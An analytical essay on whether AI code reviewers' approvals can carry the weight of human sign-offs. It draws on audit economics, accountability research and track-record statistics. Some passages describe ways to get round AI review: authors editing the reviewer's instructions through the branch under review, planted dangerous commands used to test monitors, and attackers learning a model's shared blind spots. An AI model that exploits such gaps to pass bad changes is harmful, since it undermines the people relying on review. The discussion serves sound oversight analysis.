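# Can an AI reviewer be given real stakes in what it approves?

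## What a sign-off does, and where AI now gives one

A sign-off, or approval, is a reviewer's recorded statement that a piece of work may go ahead. Engineers sign off drawings before a workshop builds from them, and editors sign off pages before they go to print. In software, sign-off is part of code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change to a program before the change takes effect. For most of the history of code review, the reviewer was a person, but by late 2026 several large software companies also let AI models approve changes. A person who approves a bad change can lose money, standing or a job. It is much less clear what a model could lose, and therefore how much its approval is worth.

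### A pull request from proposal to merge

Programmers who work together keep their code in a repository, a shared store that holds every version of every file. To make a change, a programmer usually edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. The pull request shows the diff (the lines added and removed) and lets colleagues comment. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts a large share of the world's code, launched the pull request in 2008. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the merge button stayed unavailable until at least one other developer had approved, a design that the company says "hard-wired accountability into modern software".

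Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reprints a small example from a GitHub post of 30 November 2026. A program looks up products in a database. To reduce the database's work, the program's author wants to keep each product in a cache, a fast temporary store, for 60 seconds. The author passes the number 60 to the cache, but the cache reads the number as milliseconds, so each product stays there for only 0.06 seconds and the cache has almost no effect.

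The author opens the pull request. Automated checks first build the program and run a set of tests on it. These could easily all pass, since the program still returns the right products and is merely slower than it should be. Then a reviewer reads the diff. On GitHub, a reviewer can leave a plain comment, request changes, or approve. Suppose this one wonders whether a missing product would crash the page. The diff doesn't show the answer, so the reviewer has to open a file the author didn't change, and finds that the code there already handles the case. Ruling out this false alarm took time. The reviewer also notices the 60, and requests changes.

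The author corrects the units and pushes a new commit (a saved batch of edits), which makes a different bug matter. When somebody renames a product, the program updates the database but leaves the old name in the cache. Nobody would have noticed when the cache lasted only 60 milliseconds, but now that it lasts 60 seconds, customers can see the wrong name for up to a minute. An approval of the earlier version would have given little reason to trust this one, which is why teams often have GitHub cancel an approval when new commits arrive.

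When reviewers are satisfied with a change, they record their approval. Many teams set a required-approvals rule, under which nobody can merge a pull request until it has a set number of approvals. Once the change has those approvals and has passed its checks, someone merges it, and it soon reaches customers. If it causes trouble, the team can revert it, which means undoing the merge. Reverts are easy to count, so companies commonly use them to measure how many bad changes got past review.

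*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes two jobs for code review: to find and fix problems before they ship, and to spread knowledge of the code across the team. Comments alone could do both. Approval adds permission to merge, and it lets everyone downstream stop checking. The colleague who merges the change after an approval generally has not read the diff.

### Evidence and incentive

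That colleague might be right to rely on the approval for two different reasons. If the reviewer is known to judge well, the approval is evidence that the change is sound. The reviewer may also have had something to lose, which gave them an incentive to take care with this change.

Strong evidence that a reviewer is reliable often doesn't coincide with a strong incentive to be careful. Suppose a senior engineer whose approvals over five years have almost never ended in a revert has to review a 900-line diff at six on a Friday evening, in a company where nobody traces a fault back to whoever approved it. The engineer's record is excellent evidence, but the incentive is close to nil. A new hire on probation who knows that a bad approval will come up at the next performance review will read every line twice, but may still miss the milliseconds, having never worked with a cache.

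Evidence of reliability can justify trust whatever the reviewer's motive. People rely on a kitchen scale because it has always been right, and if an AI reviewer were reliable in the same way, its lack of a career would hardly matter. But a reviewer, unlike a scale, can put in more or less effort. If someone built a good record while facing consequences, the record partly reflects the effect of those consequences, so it is a poorer guide to future work once they are gone.

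Incentive has a different limitation. It can work on a reviewer with no record, but only if the reviewer can find the fault and is in some way influenced by the penalty. Employers mostly take it for granted that penalties influence people, but whether they influence models is the main point in dispute.

### When care pays

How large does a stake have to be? Take a reviewer who will approve either way, after a skim or after a careful read. The careful read costs *c*, in time or money. If the approval proves bad and someone traces it, the reviewer bears a penalty *L*. The chance of that penalty is *d* after a careless approval and *f* after a careful one. Skimming therefore costs *dL* on average, and reading carefully costs *c* + *fL*. Care pays when *c* + *fL* is no more than *dL*, which is to say when

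(*d* − *f*)*L* ≥ *c*.

The diligence condition is that careful reading must save the reviewer more in expected penalties than the extra time is worth. Suppose a careful read takes $40 worth of time and cuts the chance of a penalty from 5% to 1%. If the penalty would cost the reviewer $500, care saves $20 on average (4% of $500), so the reviewer does better to skim. At $1,000, the savings equal the value of the time. At $2,000, care saves $80, and only a lazy or badly overworked reviewer would skip it.

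The problem is usually that the gap between *d* and *f* is too small, though people who want more careful reviewers tend to raise *L* instead. If the company traces only half of its faults to the person who approved them, *d* and *f* both halve, and the break-even penalty doubles to $2,000. If the reviewer lacks the skill for care to make much difference, *f* approaches *d* and the necessary penalty grows without limit. If blame falls at random, *d* equals *f* and no penalty can make care worthwhile for the reviewer.

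The condition also leaves out a third option, approving nothing. With a $2,000 penalty, even a careful approval costs this reviewer $60 on average: $40 of time and $20 from the 1% chance of losing $2,000. A reviewer who gains less than $60 from approving would rather send the work back. So a stake large enough to stop skimming may also block good changes.

### Copilot's approvals

GitHub used to treat an automated approval as a loophole. An author could use a script in GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, to meet the required-approvals rule with no other person involved. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting that let administrators stop such approvals from counting (GitHub, 2022). Three years later, it still promised in the subtitle of an article on review in the age of AI that developers "will always own the merge button". The article described the pull request as an understanding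 that nothing ships until a person is willing to own it.

By then the company's AI assistant, Copilot, was already reviewing pull requests, and its share grew to more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. But it could only comment until 1 September 2026. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The assessment alone does not affect merging. If an administrator turns approvals on, though, Copilot can submit an approval that counts toward the required-approvals rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", as GitHub's documentation puts it.

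The feature is in public preview and off by default. An enterprise can forbid it everywhere or leave the choice to its organizations, the accounts that group repositories together. An organization can enable it for all or some of its repositories, forbid it, or leave the choice to the people who run each repository. Those people can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, so that it can approve changes to documentation, for example, but not to payment code. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval and somebody has to request a new review.

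Other limits are easier to overlook. Copilot does not review log files, SVG images or the files that list a program's outside dependencies, and a changed dependency is a well-known way for malicious code to get in. A team that relies on Copilot's approval has to check these files some other way. Copilot also takes its custom instructions from the branch under review rather than the main code. GitHub presents this as a convenience, because authors can try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author of a change edit the instructions for the reviewer that will judge it. Few teams would allow that with a human reviewer. Excluding instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve looks like a sensible precaution.

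GitHub still advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, but the approval rule doesn't enforce this. If a repository requires one approval, Copilot's can be the only one. A few days before the change, GitHub (2026) had also extended automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent, so the author need not be human either.

For an AI reviewer, care largely means computation, which GitHub sells in tiers. According to the figures that Releasebot reprints, the median review costs $0.19 on the cheapest tier, which finds 57% of real issues, and $7.90 on the most thorough, which finds 67%. GitHub estimates these shares by comparing reviews with what other agents and people found, so they leave out bugs that everybody missed. It tested the most thorough tier only on reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. If one change in ten has a real fault,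 and somebody pays whenever a fault slips through, the better review lowers the chance of paying from 4.3% to 3.3%. By the diligence condition, the extra $7.71 is then worth spending if a missed fault costs at least $771.

The person who requests the review chooses the tier, or an administrator sets it in advance, and the bill goes to a user or an organization. Copilot neither picks the level of care nor pays for it. For that part of the decision, the customer has to bear the stake, and a penalty on the model would target the wrong party. The model controls only how well it uses the budget it gets, such as whether it opens the other file to check on the missing product or lets the question go. An incentive for the model, if there can be one, would have to affect how it uses that budget.

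### Other approvers, and who answers for them

Other companies do this too. The AI company Anthropic used to say, in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, that its review tool "won't approve PRs" because "that's still a human call". On 23 November 2026 it released a product that does approve pull requests where a team's policy allows it (*Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). According to Wang, the team behind Anthropic's coding tool already uses a classifier to decide, based on risk, whether a pull request needs approval from zero, one or two people, and some parts of the code always need a person's approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta runs that merges low-risk changes after an AI review. At the web-hosting company Vercel, an agent reviews and merges more than half of the pull requests in one large repository,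 by the company's count in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for machine learning, has adopted a version of Meta's system under the name GreenLight. In May, PyTorch (2026) planned to limit AI approvals to changes written by maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the same files, because the system is "predicated on trust of the author". The approval therefore depends in good part on the author, a known person with a reputation in the project.

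Other projects keep the sign-off for humans. The Linux kernel, for example, accepts a sign-off line only from a person. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lets its AI reviewer withhold approval, and Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* reports that the reviewer has done so almost 16,000 times for breaches of the company's engineering standards. But Cloudflare plans to keep engineers responsible for approving the fixes that its agents propose. It makes some sense to give a model a veto before a sign-off, because an author whose change is wrongly blocked will complain the same day, while a wrongly approved change may go unnoticed for months.

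Practitioners also disagree about who answers for an AI's approval. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. When one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable for how it behaves. Only 14% would hold the person who approved it accountable, though there may be no human approver in such a chain.

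The question is whether a model's approval can carry weight comparable to a human's through evidence of how well the model judges or an incentive that acts on the model itself, or only through the stake of someone else who answers for it.

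## How much weight a human's approval has, and why

People usually trust a human approval because of what the approver could lose, but having a lot to lose doesn't always prevent bad approvals. Auditors are paid to check a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fair. Credit rating agencies are paid to grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Both have far more at stake than a programmer who approves a pull request, yet both have sometimes approved things they should have rejected.

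### What an approver can lose

An auditor's largest possible loss is often a lawsuit, since investors who relied on bad accounts can sue. Reynolds and Francis (2000) pointed out in *Does Size Matter?* that a 10% fall in the market value of General Motors could have led to a suit for more than the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the Big Five, the leading accounting firms of the time.

Auditors, doctors and other licensed professionals can also lose the right to practise. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes licensing as a bargain in which a professional association gets a monopoly over the work and in return polices its members' competence.

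An approver whose mistakes become known may lose clients, a promotion or a job. Reynolds and Francis cite evidence that when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, judged an audit deficient, the local office that did the audit had more trouble keeping and winning clients than the firm's other offices. The people who worked there presumably also lost some standing with colleagues, which matters to most people even when no money depends on it.

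An approver may also have to explain what happened. In ancient Athens, according to Cranefield and Oren, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year, and those who lost the vote of confidence could face trial, exile or death. Modern versions are milder but follow similar steps: the person gives an account, the other side questions it, and somebody decides on a penalty. Many software teams leave out the penalty after an outage so that engineers will speak freely about their mistakes.

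A programmer normally has no licence to lose, and customers who sue over a bad change will sue the company. The programmer who approved it therefore risks only their job, their colleagues' opinion of them and an uncomfortable meeting.

### Future fees as collateral

A company chooses and pays its own auditor, so it is odd that anyone trusts the auditor. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) and a companion paper from the same year offered an influential explanation, which starts with the cost of getting to know a client. Suppose a company's first audit costs the auditor $120,000, and each later one costs $80,000 because the auditor already knows the business. Accounting firms compete for the client by offering a first-year price below cost, say $90,000, and expect to recover the loss later. If the price stays at $90,000, the winning firm loses $30,000 in the first year and makes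 $10,000 in each year after that.

That $10,000 a year gives the client a hold over the auditor, who may lose the money by objecting to the accounts. But if the auditor lets bad accounts through and the truth comes out, other clients may leave, because a discredited auditor's opinion is worth little to them. Suppose the chance of exposure is 5%, and exposure would drive away every other client. To keep $10,000 a year, a firm with three such clients risks an average loss of $1,000 a year (5% of the $20,000 from the other two). A firm with 200 clients risks an average loss of $99,500, so only the small firm gains by giving in. DeAngelo called the future profits from other clients a "collateral bond" and concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent.

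DeAngelo also defined audit quality in a way that suits any approval, as the market's estimate of the chance that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. If an auditor finds 80% of breaches and reports 90% of those, 72% come to light. Finding a breach takes skill and attention, while reporting it takes honesty. Collateral gives the auditor a reason to be honest, but its effect on discovery is harder to see. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, called that part of the argument very vague. They also noted that the whole argument assumes audits get much cheaper after the first year, which nobody had yet shown.

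Reynolds and Francis tested whether auditors were more lenient with clients that brought their local office more business. The largest client of each Big Five firm made up less than 0.2% of the firm's business, measured by clients' sales, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's. A local office therefore had much more reason than the firm as a whole to please a client. Of 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow in their 1996 accounts, only 224 had received a going-concern warning, in which the auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company will survive the next year. Companies that made up more of their local office's business were more likely to get a warning, so the auditors seem to have been stricter with their most important clients.

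This is good evidence that auditors are not simply bribed by their fees, but there are reasons for caution. Francis sent the paper to the SEC during a dispute over limits on auditors' consulting work, and held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five. Strict auditors may also have been protecting themselves rather than judging better. In later work, Francis wrote that the advantage of large audit firms held only under certain conditions.

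### When reputation rewards leniency

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused the rating agencies of being deliberately lax with bonds built from subprime (high-risk) mortgages. The agencies replied that the risk to their reputation kept them strict. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) examined this defence with a mathematical model and found that it holds only under certain conditions.

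*Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) describes a model in which investors don't know whether an agency is committed to the truth or will give whatever rating pays best. A project with a low rating doesn't go ahead, so the agency earns nothing from it. A high rating earns a fee, which rises with the agency's reputation. If complex products bring in most of the income, an agency that gives whatever rating pays best always has some chance of being lax. Once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates ratings, because it gains more from using its reputation to sell inflated ratings than from protecting it. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products.

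DeAngelo's large audit firm stays honest for much the same reason. If it grants one client a favour, it risks losing the fees of its 199 other clients. If all 200 wanted the same favour, the firm's future fees would become a reason to grant it.

Mathis and colleagues found that the three main agencies had given AAA, the top grade, to a growing share of subprime mortgage bonds over the previous eight years. That fits their model, but it would also fit honest error. According to Jeon and Lovo, Fitch's rating model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and it would have broken down if they fell 2%. An analyst who believed in that model could honestly give AAA grades.

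Damage to a reputation doesn't always make an approver stricter either. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker studied what happened after a procedural mistake shut Standard & Poor's out of a large part of the market for rating bonds backed by commercial mortgages. The agency eased its standards compared with its rivals and won back some of the business. Issuers choose and pay the agency, so it needed to please them, and leniency seems to have helped.

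Software teams have a mild version of this problem when authors choose their own reviewers. An author in a hurry will ask a colleague who approves quickly, and that colleague becomes a more popular reviewer with each change they approve without much scrutiny.

Concern for reputation can also lead an approver to ignore a real doubt. Jeon and Lovo describe a model in which a credit rating agency wants to look accurate but isn't sure of its own information. If nearly all borrowers repay, the agency does best to predict repayment regardless of that information. Similarly, if 95% of a company's code changes are sound, a reviewer who approves one despite a vague worry will probably turn out to be right.

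### When having to explain a decision improves it

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on how expecting to justify a judgement affects the judgement people make. Accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

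Accountability helps only under quite specific conditions. People have to know before they decide that they will answer for the decision. They have to respect the audience without knowing its views, and they must not feel pressure to justify something they have already said or done. The easiest course is to tell the audience what it wants to hear if they know what that is, or to look for excuses if they have already committed themselves. People start looking for holes in their own reasoning mainly when neither shortcut is open.

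Many code reviews don't meet these conditions. A reviewer who knows that the team lead has promised a customer the feature by Friday also knows that the lead will welcome an approval. If a fault turns up a month later, the reviewer will be tempted to defend the approval by arguing that nobody could have seen the problem.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, list experiments with mixed results. In some, accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it led them to keep putting money into losing investments, give weight to weak clues, or avoid risk indiscriminately.

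Greater caution is easy to mistake for better judgement. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 changes, ten of which are faulty, and at first blocks five of the faulty changes and five sound ones. After a reprimand, the reviewer blocks eight of the faulty changes and 20 sound ones. Bad approvals have fallen from five to two, but the reviewer has become more suspicious without getting better at telling sound changes from faulty ones. The two performances have almost exactly the same skill score under signal detection theory, a standard way of separating skill from caution.

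What people have to answer for also matters. Judging them only by results punishes bad luck and encourages tricks. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services. Judging people only by their method can lead to empty ritual, such as a reviewer ticking every box on a checklist without reading the code. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasters, suggests that the two approaches complement each other, at least when the evidence is moderately noisy.

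### How closely people read what they approve

Good results don't prove that approvers are paying attention. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports that since 2007 serious errors in the audited accounts of American public companies have been rare compared with 5%, a common rule of thumb for acceptable risk. Yet the chair of the American audit regulator described a 46% deficiency rate in its inspections as "unacceptably high". These can both be true because most companies' accounts contain no serious error before they are audited, so an auditor who did no work and signed everything would usually be correct. Doxey and colleagues reply that such an auditor would miss the errors that do occur and would prove unreliable over time. That is true, but it may take a long time, and planting a fault is a quicker way to find out whether approvers are looking.

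Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often people and an AI system stop dangerous commands. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI system that sorts commands into safe and risky) decides instead. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

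Human approval added very little to the classifier. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, however, so they had nothing to lose from a disaster and, by the diligence condition, little reason to read closely. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. That somewhat resembles the unknown audience Tetlock recommends, and it evidently wasn't enough. The planted command also came in a stream of routine ones, whereas a reviewer opens a pull request in order to judge it. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often this one blocked harmless commands in the test.

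Anthropic also looked at people with more to lose, real users whose sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these users had chosen their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. In addition, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

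Users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. The same projects are at stake in both cases, though a user can get hundreds of permission prompts in a day, while a plan shapes all the work that follows. Some users surely reject plans because they want something different, not because they found a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that people's attention depends on how often they have to decide, as well as on what they could lose.

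Code reviewers often leave no sign of having read anything either. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) studied pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. When the researchers examined reviews by hand, they found superficial ones 3.5 times as often among the silent reviews as among those with comments. Programmers call this habit an LGTM smell, after "looks good to me", the usual phrase of approval. A silent approval can still be careful, since a good change may need no comment. Pull request authors also made more commits after a silent approval than after one with comments, so the merged code sometimes differed from what the reviewer had approved.

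Voss, in *The Merge Is the Signature*, uses these figures to argue that a careful reading, a reflexive click and an automatic merge all look the same in a project's history. That is a fair point, but Voss doesn't mention that Gön and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how often teams had to reopen the related issues. Perhaps reviewers mostly skim changes that are safe to skim, which Voss accepts can be a sensible use of trust. Or perhaps reopened issues are too crude a measure to reveal the harm. The study shows that many approvals involve little reading, but it doesn't show that this makes the software worse.

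### What "comparable to a human's" should mean

A stake makes an approval more reliable only if it makes the approver look more closely or report more honestly. A penalty that only makes the approver block more of everything does neither. Liability can also compensate people harmed by a bad approval, but that compensation doesn't make the approval more reliable.

A model's approval should therefore carry about as much weight as a human's if the model finds and reports about as many faults on the same kind of work, without blocking many more sound changes. This applies whether or not the model has anything to lose.

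The standard of human review varies a great deal with the work. It is low for the fiftieth routine prompt of a session. It is probably much higher for a change to a payment system, if the reviewer knows in advance that they will be held responsible for a fault, doesn't know which verdict the boss would prefer, and wasn't chosen for being lenient. In that case, the human's stake may well make them more careful, and a model would have to match the result. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

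Reviewers' honesty is harder to compare than their attention. An auditor who reports every planted error in an exercise might still keep quiet about a real one to keep a client worth millions. A fair comparison between human and AI reviewers has to include cases where the reviewer has found a fault and someone with influence over them would rather hear that the work is fine.

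## What a record of past approvals proves

An AI reviewer can have a track record, meaning the outcomes of its past verdicts, without having a stake in what it approves. Several companies that let models approve changes have published such records, and most look excellent. How much they prove depends partly on the number of approvals, but more on which changes the model was allowed to approve.

### No failures in *n* cases

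Suppose a reviewer approves *n* changes and none of them fails. The failure rate could still be above zero, since a reviewer whose approvals fail one time in 1,000 will usually get through 100 without a failure. But a long clean record makes a high rate hard to believe. If each approval fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5%, the usual threshold, gives

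(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record of *n* cases would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound. After 100 clean cases the bound is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%.

In an experiment at Vercel, 671 changes that a model had labelled low-risk skipped human review, and the team reverted none of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the revert rate for such changes is 3/671, or 0.45%. Vercel gives 0.6%, and both figures are correct. The 3/*n* rule sets only an upper limit, so it puts the whole 5% allowance for error on that side. Vercel used a Wilson interval, a standard formula for a range with a lower and an upper limit, which allows 2.5% for error on each side. With no reverts, the Wilson upper limit is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84),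 or 0.57% for 671 changes.

Whether 0.45% is low enough depends on what a failure costs. If a failure costs $1,000, the average loss is at most $4.50 per approval, less than the cost of a few minutes of an engineer's time. If it costs $10 million, the average loss could be as high as $45,000. To show that failures happen less than once in 100,000 approvals, a reviewer needs about 300,000 approvals without a failure. Vercel's repository gets a little over 400 pull requests a week, and 58% of them merge without human review, so reaching that number would take about 25 years. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 474,000 approvals.

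Only the largest companies work at that scale. Meta's RADAR has merged 331,720 low-risk changes, with some failures, according to Adams and colleagues. Most published records are far shorter. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports more than 500 AI approvals over three months at the messaging company Customer.io with no production incidents, which gives a bound of about 0.6% on the incident rate. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, describes a pilot in *AI is approving our pull requests*. An AI approved just over 100 changes and nobody had to revert any, which gives a weaker bound of 3% on the revert rate.

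Companies also choose which results to publish. If 20 companies each tried 100 AI approvals with a true failure rate of 1%, about seven would see no failures and could truthfully announce a perfect record. The other 13 might not publish their results.

### Easy changes go to the AI

Vercel normally reverts 1.7% of changes. At that rate, it would have reverted about 11 of the 671 unreviewed changes, but it reverted none. People reviewed another 513 low-risk changes, and Vercel reverted only two of those (0.39%). Low-risk changes rarely end in a revert, whoever approves them, so most of the improvement on 1.7% comes from selecting low-risk changes.

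The remaining difference, between two reverts and none, could well be luck. If human review had no effect, both reverts would have landed in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Vercel calls that group a control group, but its engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they were presumably more likely to ask for review when they had doubts about a change. The reviewed changes may have been a little riskier to begin with. A fairer test would assign human review to low-risk changes at random. It would also have to be much bigger, with about 12,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.2% to 0.4%.

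Vercel's model also has an easier job than most reviewers. It reads the diff, title and description and decides whether the change is high-risk, such as one to payments or authentication, or low-risk, such as one to styling or documentation. It doesn't have to decide whether the code works. Its record is evidence that it sorts changes well, and that careful authors and automated tests catch most mistakes in the low-risk ones.

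At Intercom, an AI agent approves more than 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. The company reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the code that runs on its servers), compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. For the frontend, which users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These rates are grouped by who wrote the code, so they don't show how AI approval compares with human approval. Intercom describes the AI-written code as having gone through its automated approval system, but agents drive over 93% of its pull requests. If the AI-written changes are those agent-driven pull requests, people approved roughly four-fifths of them. The few changes that engineers still write by hand may also be the ones that agents can't manage, which could explain some of the difference in revert rates.

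The pilot looked at approvals, but it was too small to show much. If 0.53% of AI-written backend changes fail, any approver of ordinary quality has a 59% chance of approving 100 in a row without a failure. Intercom's agent also refuses to approve large changes. This is sensible and encourages engineers to split up their work, but it also improves the agent's record.

Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged by Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Before a pull request is opened, an agent runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh session. The pull request then goes through more automated tests, AI reviewers that look for bugs in parallel, other agents that vote on each finding, and a separate security review. After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version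 before customers get it. Any of these checks could have lowered the revert rate, as could better coding models or smaller changes. The figures are good evidence that the process as a whole works, but they don't compare AI-approved changes with human-approved ones.

The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. If merges doubled and the share reverted fell by 40%, the team would still have 20% more reverts. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges at the company, which makes software for monitoring other software, rose from about 30 to about 74 on its busiest weekdays. Incidents rose by roughly the same proportion, so customers had more failures even though the failure rate barely changed.

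Meta's results look even better. The revert rate for changes that RADAR reviewed was a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth. But RADAR reviews only changes that meet Meta's eligibility rules, and many of them also need a low score from a model that predicts risk. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged changes, with no help from the reviewer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and they don't present the comparison as an estimate of RADAR's effect.

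Comparing merge rates within the same repositories can reverse a result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the changes from one group of AI agents and 78.9% of those from people. Within the same repositories, however, the agents' changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's. These agents had apparently done much of their work in repositories that merge nearly everything.

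Something similar may explain Intercom's tenfold difference. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged changes from five AI agents and from people in popular open-source projects in 2025. Within the same repositories, the agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Today's agents are better, and Intercom's engineers may use them more skilfully. Still, Intercom would need a comparison within similar work before crediting its AI with the difference.

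Broader data show worse results than the companies' own reports. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani, who also co-wrote the Claude Code team's much more positive account, cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Across 22,000 developers, incidents per pull request rose 242.7% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. These figures cover all uses of AI, not just approvals, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways, so they have the same weakness as the companies' reports.

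### Faults that nobody reverts

A team reverts a change when somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. A cache that holds products for 60 milliseconds instead of 60 seconds makes a program slower, and the mistake might stay in the code for years. A security hole causes no trouble until somebody exploits it.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) informally checked personal logs and counted 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change that Anthropic's Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. One bug let a user read another user's files, and another counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. Either could have gone unnoticed for weeks. The count is rough, as paddo admits, because 12 of the 29 came from one large pull request, some of the bugs may have been introduced after Claude's review, and Claude itself judged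 which findings were real.

Even when a team finds a fault, it may not revert the change. The Claude Code team can turn off a new feature with a switch or merge a correction on top, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. Follow-up fixes are a better measure than reverts, though harder to collect. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used an AI judge, checked against human readers, to confirm that each fix corrected the earlier change. They found such a fix within 30 days for 4.5% of the agents' merged changes, and half of the fixes came in the first week. The method misses fixes that took longer than 30 days or were made in different files.

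Undetected faults weaken the bound. If only a share *q* of bad approvals ends in a revert, then *n* approvals without a revert put the rate of bad approvals below 3/(*qn*). If Vercel reverts half of its bad changes, its bound rises from 0.45% to 0.9%. If it reverts one in ten, the bound rises to 4.5%. Nobody knows *q* for subtle security holes, which are among the faults that matter most.

### New versions, copies and unfamiliar work

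A human reviewer with a good record last year is still the same person this year. An AI reviewer's model may be only a few months old, and its owner can change its instructions or tools at any time. Strictly speaking, each such update starts a new record. Vercel's model can approve about 3,000 changes in three months, which is enough to bound the failure rate at 0.1% if none of them fails, but a new version may then restart the count.

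The old record still has some value, because versions of a model can share habits. In one of paddo's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol dropped the same instruction in all four runs, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, dropped it too. But a team can't tell in advance which strengths and weaknesses will carry over. According to paddo, Anthropic addresses this by turning every past incident into a test for the reviewer. If a new prompt, tool or model doesn't raise the score on those tests, the team discards it.

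Meta uses recent records to decide which automated sources of code can merge changes without human review. Many of these sources are runbooks, sets of written instructions that an AI agent follows to make one kind of change. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, with few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Two runbooks that make identical changes can be treated differently if one has a history of reverts. The rule keeps the evidence recent, but none of the published criteria resets the record when a runbook switches to a new model.

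The 3/*n* rule also assumes that failures are independent. A hundred sessions of one model largely share the same blind spots, which vary more among a hundred human reviewers. On one change that paddo used as a test, Claude Opus failed the same two checks in all four runs. If a reviewer model cannot detect a certain kind of bug, it may approve that bug every time, at every company that uses it. Ten thousand good approvals would not reveal this if none of those changes contained the bug. Many failures can then happen at once, for example when attackers learn what the model misses. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. There may be little even if the models come from different companies, since different models can make the same errors.

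A record of past approvals is also a poor guide to how a reviewer will handle different kinds of work. Approving thousands of successful changes to colours and help pages is hardly a reason to let a model approve changes to payments. Similarly, a record of reviewing honest authors' mistakes gives little idea of how the reviewer will handle someone who disguises a dangerous change.

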